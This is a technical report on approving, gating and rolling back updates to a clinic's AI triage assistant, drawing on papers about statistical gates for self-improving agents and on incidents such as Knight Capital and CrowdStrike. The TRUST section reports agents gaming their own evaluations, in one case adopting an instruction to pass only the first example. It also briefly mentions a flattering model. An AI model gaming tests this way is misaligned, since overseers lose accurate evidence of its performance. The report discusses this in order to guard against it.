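| Each candidate must be acceptable relative to | Worsening candidates: final sensitivity (78.8% at the start) | Alternating candidates: final sensitivity (69.7% at the start) |
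|---|---|---|
| The latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far (BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% |

With alternating candidates, the product soon became so much better than the first version that almost any candidate could pass a comparison with that version. The policy approved more than 40 updates in 100 rounds, and the product repeatedly lost earlier gains.

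Testing against both the original and the latest version, as the FDA advises, is enough in most cases, but it can miss a decline that happens in two steps. Suppose the original assistant misses 4 per cent of urgent messages and an update reduces this to 2.5. The next version misses 3.2 per cent, and the one after that 3.9. Each of the last two is within 1 point of its predecessor and better than the original, but together they have raised the miss rate by 1.4 points, or 56 urgent messages a month. The committee would detect this only by comparing the last candidate with the best version it had approved. This comparison takes little work, because the quality office can run an old version on messages that the nurses have already labelled.

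The original version may also get worse at sorting patients' messages as those messages change, which would make it an easier standard to match. If a new drug caused the original to miss 10 per cent of current urgent messages, a candidate that also missed 10 per cent would probably pass. The record therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on misses, like the 7 per cent it already sets for each patient group.

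As the versions accumulate, the original and the candidate will also sort more of the test messages differently, which makes the comparison less precise. If they differed on 6 per cent of the messages instead of 3, a candidate exactly as good as the original would pass only 57 per cent of the time.

### How a test set wears out

Feng and colleagues assumed that new patients would supply fresh test data for every candidate. At the clinics, nurses need about 280 hours to find 2,000 urgent messages, so the quality office will want to reuse the same set. The team then learns something about those particular messages from each result. If the team keeps whatever scored well and builds on it, later candidates can end up performing better on the test set than on other patient messages, even if the team never sees the test messages.

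*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. An agent that answered questions from Wikipedia articles tried to improve by editing its memory and its rules for choosing articles. It used the same 20 questions to think of changes and to test them, and kept any change that raised its score. Its score on those questions rose by 24.4 points on average. On 100 other questions, its score was 5.1 points above its starting level after the first round, but 2.2 points below that level by the tenth.

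In one accepted change, for example, the agent stored a question it had failed, about an album of Lady Gaga remixes, together with the answer. The next time it saw the question, it got full marks. But the agent also retrieved this memory for a new question about a South Korean boy group, because both questions contained the word "album". This changed which articles the agent read, and it missed the one that named the group's founder. It still gave the right answer but cited the wrong evidence, so it scored zero. Across all the new questions, the change reduced the average score from 54.6 to 48.0 per cent.

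A test set can last longer if each test reveals less about it. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout for this purpose in 2015. The analysts have their own working data, and a program holds a hidden set that they cannot see. When they ask how well a model does, the program compares the model's results on the two sets. If the results are close, the program returns the one from the working data, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the result from the hidden set with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a budget, and when the budget is gone the analysts need new data. They can therefore ask a great many questions, provided few of their models fit the working data much better than the hidden set.

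Blum and Hardt's Ladder, from the same year, was designed for competitions in which people submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set amount. Otherwise the old score stays, so a competitor who submits many slight variations learns very little from them.

Feng and colleagues point out that neither method can evaluate a model that uses information nobody had recorded before. If the assistant began to read patients' medication lists, old test messages stored without those lists couldn't show how well it used them.

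The clinics' quality office already reports only whether a candidate met each condition, which helps protect the test set. If every candidate so far has failed, the team knows only that, and cannot tailor its next candidate to individual test messages. On a single condition, there are only 211 possible sequences of twenty results with at most two passes, so the team can learn little from them about 2,000 messages. If the office reported the exact number of misses each time, there would be far more possible sequences, and the team could detect the effect of every small adjustment.

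### Dividing a fixed error budget

Programs that improve themselves can propose a new version every few minutes, so their developers need an automatic gate, a rule that decides whether each new version replaces the current one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate called SGM. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from data, so SGM accepts statistical evidence instead.

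The procedure has five steps:

1. The system proposes changes and may try them out on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score and the sampling method.
3. Before it sees any test result, it sets aside an error level $\alpha_k$ from a total budget $\delta$.
4. It tests both versions on fresh data and adopts the candidate only if the evidence for an improvement meets that level.
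5. It records the attempt. The error level stays spent even if the candidate fails or the test breaks off.

If each test respects its own level, the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most the sum of the levels:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false acceptance}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

The candidates don't have to be independent, and the team doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. With a budget of 5 per cent, the first test gets a level of 2.5 per cent, the tenth about 0.045 per cent and the twentieth about 0.012 per cent. Wu and colleagues warn that a restart must not reset the count, since that would create a new budget.

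A stricter level makes good candidates less likely to pass. Suppose the clinics kept their 1-point margin and divided a 5 per cent budget equally among twenty candidates. Each test would have a level of 0.25 per cent, and a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass 41 per cent of the time instead of 83. To restore the 83 per cent, the quality office would need about 4,200 urgent messages instead of 2,000. Under the declining schedule, with 2,000 messages, an equally good twentieth candidate would pass 14 per cent of the time.

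SGM is stricter than this, because a candidate has to be better than the incumbent. It is therefore safe to compare each candidate only with the incumbent, since the score can fall only if a rare false acceptance occurs. This guarantee holds only while the scoring method and the population stay the same, so it does not hold when the goal itself changes with training. It also requires that no candidate can alter the test or the record of the budget.

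Proving a small improvement can take an enormous amount of data. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for one simple version of their test:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the true improvement and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing it. If a candidate reduced missed urgent messages by 0.5 points, and the clinics wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at a level of 2.5 per cent, they would need about 814,000 urgent messages by this formula, or 17 years' worth. The number is so large because the formula allows for the two versions disagreeing on every message. A test like the one in the committee's record is based on how often they actually disagree, and would need about 9,400 urgent messages.

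Without such a gate, a long series of updates often includes a mistake. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a program that calculates integrals. When the program adopted every change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 per cent of the series included at least one that did not actually improve it.

SGM can apply to a particular trained model or to a training procedure, but evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other. To approve their retraining procedure, the clinics would have to train several models with it and test their average performance, which still wouldn't guarantee that each model was good.

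### Evidence in the form of bets

An ordinary test is valid only if the sample size is fixed beforehand. If the quality office checked the results after every hundred messages and stopped as soon as the candidate passed, the chance of a false pass would exceed 5 per cent. Some newer gates avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets.

The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each test question. If the candidate is unacceptable, the bets are fair at best, so on average the money doesn't grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1 in 100. A gate with an error level of 1 per cent can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 100 units, however many questions that takes. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value.

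PACE (Shawn, 2026) applies a test of this kind to each candidate separately. According to Gao and colleagues, it limits the chance of a false acceptance in a single round but not over the whole series. If the limit is 5 per cent a round and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of thirty candidates that should only just be rejected could be as high as 79 per cent.

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, covers the whole series but has a less ambitious goal than SGM. It is meant to limit the share of accepted updates that do serious damage. The gate accepts a candidate only if the evidence contradicts the default assumption that $\Delta_t \le -\varepsilon$, where $\Delta_t$ is the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss. In the main experiment, $\varepsilon$ was 10 percentage points.

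For each question, let $Y$ be 1 if only the candidate answers correctly, 0 if only the incumbent does, and one half if they do equally well. An update that loses exactly 10 points has an average $Y$ of 0.45. After $m$ questions the gate's money is

$$M_m = \prod_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 + \eta\,\frac{Y_i - u_i}{u_i}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the share staked and $u_i$ is 0.45 plus an allowance for test questions that earlier rounds have already used. At a stake of one half with no allowance, a win multiplies the money by 1.61, a loss halves it, and a tie multiplies it by 1.06. Ties count slightly in the candidate's favour because a candidate that keeps equalling the incumbent is probably not 10 points worse.

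TRUST averages four versions of this calculation, with stakes of 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Five wins and 35 ties on 40 new questions would turn one unit into about 128. If one tie were a loss instead, the result would be about 35.

The amount the gate requires depends on its spending rule. Let $B_t$ be what remains of the error budget, which started at 0.30 in the experiment, and let $R_{t-1}$ be the number of updates accepted so far. The error level for round $t$ is

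$$\alpha_t = \rho_t\, B_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1)$$

up to a maximum, and the gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches $1/\alpha_t$. The share $\rho_t$ is normally one divided by the number of rounds left. A language model reads the proposal and the history, and can raise the share for a promising candidate or lower it for a doubtful one. The gate then deducts $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$ from the budget.

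In a series of 30 rounds with the normal shares, each round uses 0.01 of the budget. Before any acceptance, the level is 1 per cent and the gate requires 100 units. After four acceptances, the level is 5 per cent and the gate requires only 20. The gate becomes easier to pass whether or not the four earlier updates were good, because one bad update among five is a smaller proportion than one out of one.

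The proof of the guarantee follows the same reasoning. A bad update that passes in round $t$ adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the final proportion of bad updates, and it passes with probability at most $\alpha_t$. Its expected contribution is therefore at most the amount deducted for that round, and the deductions cannot total more than the original 0.30. The guarantee holds even if the language model misjudges every candidate.

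### How TRUST performed

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that answered questions from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), answered reading questions that often involved arithmetic (DROP) or wrote programs (APPS). The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash. They changed their own instructions, memory, choice of documents and working steps, but not the models' weights. The researchers repeated each 30-round series five times for each combination of task and model. In each round, the gate could use up to 40 questions from a pool of 200. The researchers measured the results on 300 other questions.

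The experiments compared TRUST with PACE, two versions of SGM, and a greedy rule that accepted any candidate with a higher score on the sampled questions. The figures below are averages over the six combinations.

| Gate | Final gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Largest fall during a series (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 23.6 | 45.59% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 0.01 |
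| SGM, Bernstein test | 0.0 | none accepted | 0.0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 0.05 |

The greedy rule's mistakes could be large. In one programming series, it accepted an instruction to stop once the program would pass the first example in the task. Four of the 40 sampled problems improved and two got worse, raising the average from 60.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on the 300 test problems the average fell from 75.1 to 67.0 per cent. On a problem about days off in a Martian year, for instance, the new version wrote a program that handled the first example, with exactly two full weeks, but failed on the second, which had only two days.

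TRUST avoided most such updates but also rejected most of the good ones. It accepted between 11 and 21 per cent of the candidates that would have improved the agent, compared with 38 to 60 per cent for the greedy rule. Its average final gain was still slightly higher, though the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The researchers had planted weaknesses in all the agents at the start, so after a gate missed one useful repair, there would often be another chance to make one. There might be fewer such chances with a mature product.

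TRUST compares less favourably with the other gates than the paper's summary suggests. PACE offers no guarantee over the series, yet it accepted a smaller share of useless updates and finished only 2.4 points behind TRUST. The standard errors imply that all of TRUST's useless acceptances occurred in two of its thirty series, and in one of those they made up half of the accepted updates. Thirty series are too few to show how often that would happen.

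The SGM gates accepted only three updates across all their series, partly because the test was small. With 40 questions, Wu and colleagues' Hoeffding formula would require a measured improvement of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. SGM also had to establish an improvement, while TRUST only had to rule out a 10-point loss. When Gao and colleagues set TRUST's tolerated loss to zero for one task and model, it accepted no updates. Much of TRUST's advantage over SGM therefore seems to come from its more lenient requirement, and less from how it allocates its budget.

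### What the guarantee leaves out

TRUST's guarantee assumes that reusing questions and giving the agent feedback on them from earlier rounds inflates a bad candidate's apparent score by no more than a fixed amount, equivalent to 2 percentage points in the main experiment. A series of 30 rounds could draw 1,200 times from a pool of 200 questions, so each question might come up six times. Gao and colleagues give no method for finding the right amount from data. In their experiment with 20 reused questions, the apparent gain was 24 points while the real gain disappeared. That test was harsher than the main experiment, but it shows that 2 points isn't a safe general limit.

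For Wikipedia questions with DeepSeek, 23 per cent of the accepted updates brought no improvement when there was no allowance for reuse. With the standard allowance, this fell to 10 per cent. Tripling the allowance eliminated such updates but also reduced the final gain from 11.6 to 7.1 points.

The guarantee also does not cover losses smaller than the tolerated one. At the settings in the main experiment, an update that lowered the score by 9 points would not count as an error. If the clinics applied the same 10-point limit to urgent messages, one update could raise the share missed from 4 to almost 14 per cent, or from 160 to nearly 560 messages a month, without exceeding the limit. They could set the limit at 1 point, but the money would then grow slowly. Even with a well-chosen stake, a candidate as good as the incumbent would need roughly 3,000 urgent messages to reach 100 units.

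Gao and colleagues tested a looser limit with Wikipedia questions and DeepSeek, raising the tolerated loss from 10 to 15 points. The final gain hardly changed, but the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement rose from 10 to 58 per cent, and the largest fall during a series grew from 0.02 to 5.3 points.

Even for losses that do count, TRUST limits only the expected share of accepted updates that have them. With a budget of 0.30, an average of three in ten accepted updates could be unacceptable, whether each loses 11 points or 50. The limit applies to the average over many possible series, so a single series can exceed it.

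TRUST is also exposed to bio-creep, because it compares each candidate with the latest version and tolerates a loss. Ten updates that each lost 5 points would halve the score of an agent that started at 100 per cent, yet none would count as an error. Gao and colleagues derive a lower limit for the final gain, but it subtracts these tolerated losses, so it offers little protection against them. Their agents started out poor and had large improvements available, so the experiment didn't test for slow decline.

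### A rule for the clinics

The committee can combine parts of these schemes. It could set an error budget of 5 per cent for two years of quarterly retraining, which allows eight candidates, each tested at a level of 0.625 per cent. Every candidate would have to stay within the 1-point margin of the original assistant, the latest version and the best version so far, and below a fixed ceiling on misses. The committee doesn't need to divide the 0.625 per cent among these comparisons, because a candidate has to pass all of them.

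A candidate as good as the version it is compared with would pass a single comparison only 53 per cent of the time with 2,000 urgent messages, but 88 per cent of the time with 4,000. The nurses would have to read another 100,000 messages to find the additional 2,000, but the quality office could use all 4,000 for all eight candidates if it kept reporting only passes and failures. It should still add some recent messages each quarter, because an unchanging set would not reveal data drift.

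The team could also retrain less often. With four candidates in two years instead of eight, each test could use a significance level of 1.25 per cent, and an equally good candidate would pass 63 per cent of the time on the original 2,000 messages. A candidate withdrawn before its test uses none of the budget, so the team has a reason to submit only candidates that did well in its own experiments.

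## Rehearsing the rollback

Even a strict error budget occasionally lets a bad candidate through, and a good one can perform badly once patients write about something no test covered. In either case, the clinics need a rehearsed way to return to the earlier version.

### What to keep

In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) list what their sales forecaster needs for a rollback besides the old model file: matching data definitions, matching calibration (the adjustment that makes stated uncertainty fit actual errors), the old input format, and the old map that assigns products and regions to larger groups. Without the old map, a company that had redrawn its sales regions since the last update would give the old model figures for areas it was not trained on. They propose this arrangement but have not tested it.

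The clinics' assistant has more parts, and an update could change any of them:

| Part | What can happen if a rollback restores the old weights but not this part |
|---|---|
| System prompt and settings | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Input definitions | The old model expects a patient's age in years and receives an age band |
| Calibration | The old model applies the new model's threshold for "urgent" |
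| Search index | The old model looks up medical information in an index it can't use properly |
| Memory | The old model relies on notes about patients that the faulty one wrote |
| Tool permissions | The old model can cancel appointments, although nobody tested it with that power |

Several of these mistakes produce no error message. Suppose the assistant gives each message a score and marks it urgent if the score is above a threshold. The new version gives higher scores, so the team raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. If a rollback restores the old model but leaves the threshold at 0.5, every urgent message that the old model scores between 0.3 and 0.5 will go to the routine queue.

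Memory is harder to restore. Going back to the notes from before the update would discard whatever patients have reported since, such as a new allergy. Keeping the current notes would expose the old model to the faulty version's conclusions. The clinics could record which version wrote each note, so that after a rollback the old model could use patients' own words and ignore the faulty version's conclusions until a nurse had checked them.

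A clinic that rents its model can roll back only to a version the supplier still offers. Its approval of an update should therefore expire, or name a different fallback, before the supplier retires that version.

### How a reversal made Knight Capital's losses worse

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a software update in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the cause. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

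A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the old code, in which the flag started Power Peg, but incoming orders still carried the flag for its new purpose. As a result, Power Peg started on those seven servers as well.

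Knight also had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally. A halt would have limited the loss even before anyone understood the cause. An approval should therefore describe how to stop the system as well as how to restore it.

### When the failed version blocks the way back

The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update quickly in July 2024, but its customers took days to recover. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update was meant to help the company's Windows software recognise new attack methods. It required 21 inputs, but the software supplied 20. According to The Hacker News (2024), this mismatch was the most prominent of several causes of the crash.

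CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that by then the file had sent more than 8 million computers into a loop of restarts. Many crashed before they could download the correction, so people had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that the number of machines online was back to over 97 per cent of its earlier level by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

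A rollback therefore shouldn't depend on the version that failed. The clinics would break this rule if warnings about the assistant reached the doctor on call through the assistant's own urgent queue, because a version that missed urgent messages could miss the warnings too.

The United Nations rule on vehicle software, Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to ensure that a vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. The vehicle may start an update only if it has enough power to complete it and, if necessary, to recover. These requirements concern failed installations, so they don't guarantee that the previous version can be restored after an update that installs correctly but makes the car behave worse.

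For the clinics, a safe state could mean switching the assistant off and having nurses read every message. At ten seconds each, 6,700 messages a day would take almost 19 hours of nursing time. The clinics could manage that for a day or two if they had arranged the staff beforehand.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate receives the same live messages as the incumbent, but only the incumbent's results reach patients and staff. Kazemzadeh and Naderi place this step after tests on historical data and before a limited pilot.

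*Governed Capability Evolution* includes rollback in a seven-stage pipeline for robots' skills. The system registers a new version, checks its compatibility, tests it in isolation, runs it in shadow, activates it under conditions, monitors it, and restores the old version if necessary. Of the faults found by isolated testing and shadow running in the simulations, 40 per cent appeared only in shadow running. Isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, in which a new version repeated its attempts too often, because the fault appeared only with realistic timing.

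The clinics could use shadow running to check the sorting without exposing any patient to the candidate's mistakes. The current version and the candidate would both sort every message, and nurses would read the messages to find the urgent ones each version had missed.

Running the candidate without sending its replies to patients would reveal less about those replies. Each patient's next message responds to what the incumbent sent, so nobody would learn whether the candidate's reply had been easier to follow. If the candidate tries to use a tool, for example to cancel an appointment, the software should record the request and return a simulated confirmation. The conversation may then go differently than it would have after a real confirmation.

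### Releasing to a tenth of patients

In a staged release, the team gives the candidate to a small share of users and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. The clinics could start with 10 per cent of patients, chosen at random. Assigning by patient instead of by message keeps each person on one version. The other 90 per cent provide a comparison over the same days, so the team is less likely to blame the update for the effects of a change in what patients write about.

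Knight had also installed its code in stages over several days. But the trading programme that used the code began on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the code would handle the programme's orders. A staged release provides evidence about how an update behaves in use only if the update handles real requests at each stage.

Suppose the candidate passes its tests but misses 8 per cent of urgent messages in use, instead of the usual 4, because patients have begun to describe something the test set lacked. The number of urgent messages needed to detect this is roughly

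$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is 0.04 and $p_1$ is 0.08. The two constants allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The answer is about 190. In practice, the quality office could order a rollback if it found 13 or more misses among 190 urgent messages. Because misses come in whole numbers, the actual chances would be about 4 and 76 per cent.

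At a 10 per cent release, the candidate handles about 13 urgent messages a day, so collecting 190 takes 14 days. At full release it takes 1.4 days. In both cases, the faulty version handles 190 urgent messages and misses about eight more than usual. If nurses could check every message immediately, the small release would prevent none of this harm and would only delay the discovery of the fault.

A 10 per cent release helps when the checks are late. If nurses' findings arrive after seven days, the faulty version keeps sorting messages during that week. It sorts about 93 further urgent messages at a 10 per cent release and 933 at full release, which means about 4 extra misses instead of 37.

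A shortage of nurses has a similar effect. To find 190 urgent messages, they have to read about 9,500, which takes 26 hours, or less than two hours a day over 14 days. If they could spare no more time at full release, they would still need 14 days, and about 1,900 urgent messages would go through the faulty version in the meantime.

People take time to respond even to an obvious failure. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed before it withdrew the file. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024) lists staged deployment among the company's later changes, along with customer control over when such updates arrive.

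### Removing inputs gradually

*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged release that Meta designed to be reversible. Meta's advertising models use thousands of features, or inputs derived from people's behaviour. Removing some of them saves money, but a model that relies on a feature can do worse when it suddenly disappears. Meta's system gradually withholds the feature from more requests, usually 1 to 5 per cent more each day in large rollouts, while the model adapts by training continually on new data.

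In an online experiment with 50 important features, removing them abruptly reduced performance by 0.83 per cent during the rollout, compared with 0.37 per cent for gradual removal. The system can pause or reverse a rollout automatically when a measure crosses a safety threshold, and operators can do the same by hand. Changing one setting restores the original inputs immediately, without retraining.

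But it doesn't bring back the original model. At 2 per cent a day, 60 per cent of requests would lack the feature after 30 days, and the model would have been adapting to its absence for a month. Restoring the feature at once would be another abrupt change. Di and colleagues report no results from a reversal, so it is unclear how much this matters. The clinics can avoid the problem by freezing both versions' weights until the staged release ends.

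### Who may order a rollback

Knight's internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault before the market opened. The messages weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the losses began, the company had no procedure for responding. The approval should therefore name the person or program that will act on each signal.

| Signal | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 per cent of messages get no result for ten minutes | Software | Restore the old version automatically |
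| A reply contains dangerous advice | Doctor on call | Stop all automatic replies, then decide within an hour whether to roll back |
| 13 or more misses among 190 urgent messages | Quality office | Order a rollback |
| Nurses report that replies seem odd | Quality office | Hold the release at its present share and test the complaint |

The doctor and the quality office shouldn't need the committee's permission to restore a version it already approved. An unnecessary rollback would mean a few days of stiff replies for the clinics, while a delay could leave urgent messages unread. Releasing the candidate again should require the committee's consent. The team that trained the candidate shouldn't be the only group able to order a rollback, since it wants the release to succeed.

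Automatic rollback suits faults that software can recognise reliably. It is riskier when the signal is ambiguous, because false alarms could switch patients back and forth between versions. *Governed Capability Evolution* also includes milder responses, such as returning a version to shadow running or limiting it to safer settings. The clinics could restrict a doubtful candidate to questions about opening times while they investigate.

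### Running and timing a rehearsal

The clinics can rehearse on a separate copy of the system, using old messages. The staff who would be on duty in an emergency should follow the written instructions without help from the engineers who built the update.

1. The quality office plants a fault, such as 13 missed urgent messages, and waits to see who notices.
2. The person responsible orders the rollback, using the same phone numbers and passwords as in a real case.
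3. The engineer on duty restores every part of the old version and decides what to do with messages that are halfway through processing.
4. The quality office compares the hashes with the approved record, and checks that the old version sorts a fixed set of messages as it did before.
5. Someone confirms that no patient's messages still go to the candidate.

The office records how long each step takes. Suppose the warning goes unread for 40 minutes, finding the doctor takes 20, loading the weights takes 30 and rebuilding the old search index takes 90. The rollback would then take three hours, and the clinics could halve that by keeping a copy of the index.

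About 17 urgent messages arrive in three hours. If the faulty version misses 8 per cent of them instead of 4, the delay causes less than one extra miss, so the clinics would gain more from detecting the fault earlier than from rolling back faster. Delay does more harm when the failure is severe. A version that missed every urgent message would miss all 17 in that time, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. The time limit should therefore depend on the worst failure the clinics consider plausible.

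A test copy may also differ from the real system, so once the rehearsal works on the copy, the clinics could repeat it on live messages at a quiet hour during the 10 per cent stage. Patients would then return to the incumbent model, which the committee has already approved.

### What happened in simulated robots

*Governed Capability Evolution* is one of the few papers to measure how often a rollback works. Before activating a new version, the paper's pipeline checks whether the rest of the system can still use it, whether existing safety rules cover everything it may do, whether its behaviour has changed too much, and whether the system could recover if it failed. The recovery check tests whether the old version will still load and whether the monitor can still recognise known signs of failure.

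An update can improve a system's performance but make it harder to roll back. In an example from the paper, a new version of a robot's grasping skill succeeds more often, but it uses 40 per cent more force and skips an alignment check before each grasp. The check was optional, so skipping it breaks no safety rule. But the rollback procedure relied on that alignment, so the robot is now harder to recover.

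To test rollback, the researchers activated new versions and then disturbed the simulated robot arm in four ways. They called these disturbances drift.

| Kind of drift | Rollbacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 78.3% |
| Shifted inputs, such as objects in unfamiliar positions | 80.0% |
| Delayed movements | 81.7% |
| All three together | 78.3% |

There were 12 attempts with each of the four kinds of drift for each of five random seeds, or 240 in total. The rates for the four kinds are too close to the overall 79.6 per cent to show that any kind was harder than the others.

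About one in five rollbacks failed, meaning they did not restore a safe, working state. The paper lists possible reasons, including corrupted data, mismatched software, a late trigger and the loss of a safe way to stop, but doesn't report how often each occurred or how many failures left the robot in danger rather than just unable to work.

The researchers calculated that the success rate would fall to 58.3 per cent without the recovery check, and to 52.1 per cent without monitoring after activation. They derived both figures largely from the full system's records and didn't repeat every experiment, so the figures are less certain than the main result. The success rate could also be lower for physical robots, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding something when the rollback begins.

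These rates are a poor guide to how often a rollback would fail at the clinics, but they are a reason not to rely on one successful rehearsal. If one rollback in five failed, ten rehearsals in a row would still succeed about 11 per cent of the time. The clinics would need 14 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high at 95 per cent confidence. They could run most of these rehearsals automatically on the test copy, with a different disturbance each time, such as a full disk or a lost network connection.

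### When the old version is no longer safe

The version kept for rollback can become dangerous while nobody is using it. Someone may discover that a carefully worded message makes it reveal other patients' details, or data drift may make it miss urgent messages more often. Phone makers often block old software with known security holes so that an attacker can't reinstall it. This can also stop an owner from going back after a bad update.

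A rollback can also remove repairs made since the update. If the clinics restored the old system prompt, they would lose any emergency line the on-call doctor had since added about a recalled drug. The engineer would have to add the line again, and nobody would have tested the old prompt with that line in it. The rehearsal should include one such repair, so that staff have practised adding it again and running a quick test on old messages.

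The quality office can check the stored version each quarter, when it compares the new candidate with earlier ones on recent messages. If the stored version exceeds the ceiling on missed urgent messages, the committee should choose another fallback, perhaps a different version or the nurses themselves, before it releases anything. The committee should also decide in advance whether a version whose approval has lapsed may run for a few days in an emergency. Kazemzadeh and Naderi apply a similar limit to sales plans, allowing a company to reuse its last approved plan only up to a certain age.

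### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the old version changes what the assistant does next, but it doesn't reinstate a cancelled appointment or retract a reply that a patient has already followed. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, people had already received advice from it.

Other systems may also have used the faulty results. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, a rollback leaves in place any forecasts that planners have already used, and the company issues a correction that identifies the affected versions and the follow-up needed. The clinics can do the same only if they record which version handled each message. With checks running a week late, a rollback would leave nurses with a week of unchecked messages to read. That is about 4,700 messages, or 13 hours of work, at a 10 per cent release, and about 47,000 messages, or 130 hours, at full release.

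The faulty version can also affect later ones through their training data. If the team next retrains the assistant using the queue each message ended up in as the correct answer, the new version will learn the same mistake from every urgent message that the faulty one marked routine. The team has to remove those messages from the training data or have nurses relabel them. If it has already trained another model on them, it needs to withdraw that model too.

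Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer can delete its own copy and warn users, but other people may have already downloaded the model, modified it or built it into products. Any staged release therefore has to happen before publication. The developer can first offer the model on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it.

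## Granting the approval and setting its end

The clinics' safety committee now has tests for the update, a change budget and a rehearsed rollback. Someone still has to sign an approval that specifies when the permission ends.

### Who signs

A US federal agency may not run a computer system until one senior manager, the authorising official, has granted it an authorisation to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the method that agencies follow, says that only this official can accept the system's risk on the agency's behalf (NIST, 2021). A deputy may do the preparatory work but cannot sign the authorisation. The system's owner can't be the authorising official, because that would be a conflict of interest.

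The official bases the decision on a package that includes the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a plan for correcting any faults the assessors found. If the system handles personal information, as the clinics' assistant does, a senior privacy official has to review the package first.

Having someone outside the team sign the approval removes one motive for approving a bad update. After two months' work on a model, the team's head may accept a result of 1.15 as close enough to a limit of 1. The clinics' medical director has less reason to do so, but she may not notice that a test of 500 messages was too small. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with other US bank regulators, recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and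 the standing to get it changed. It adds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure.

A committee can combine these qualities, but each member may assume that another has read the test report. NIST allows several officials to authorise a system jointly if they all accept the risk. The clinics could have the medical director sign for the committee, and require a statistician from outside the team to confirm in writing that the tests were large enough.

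### What approval boards achieve

Software teams often send their changes for approval to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim studied such approvals for their book *Accelerate* (2018), and Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the main finding. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The three concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval process.

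The result is weaker for boards that see only some changes. *Chapter 7*, a set of notes on the book, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate significantly with performance. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a later survey in which sending every change to a board was unrelated to failures or availability, but effective change management in general correlated strongly with better availability.

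DORA, the research programme behind *Accelerate*, returned to the question in 2019. Its *Streamlining change approval* says the data supported the explanation that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail and do more damage when they fail.

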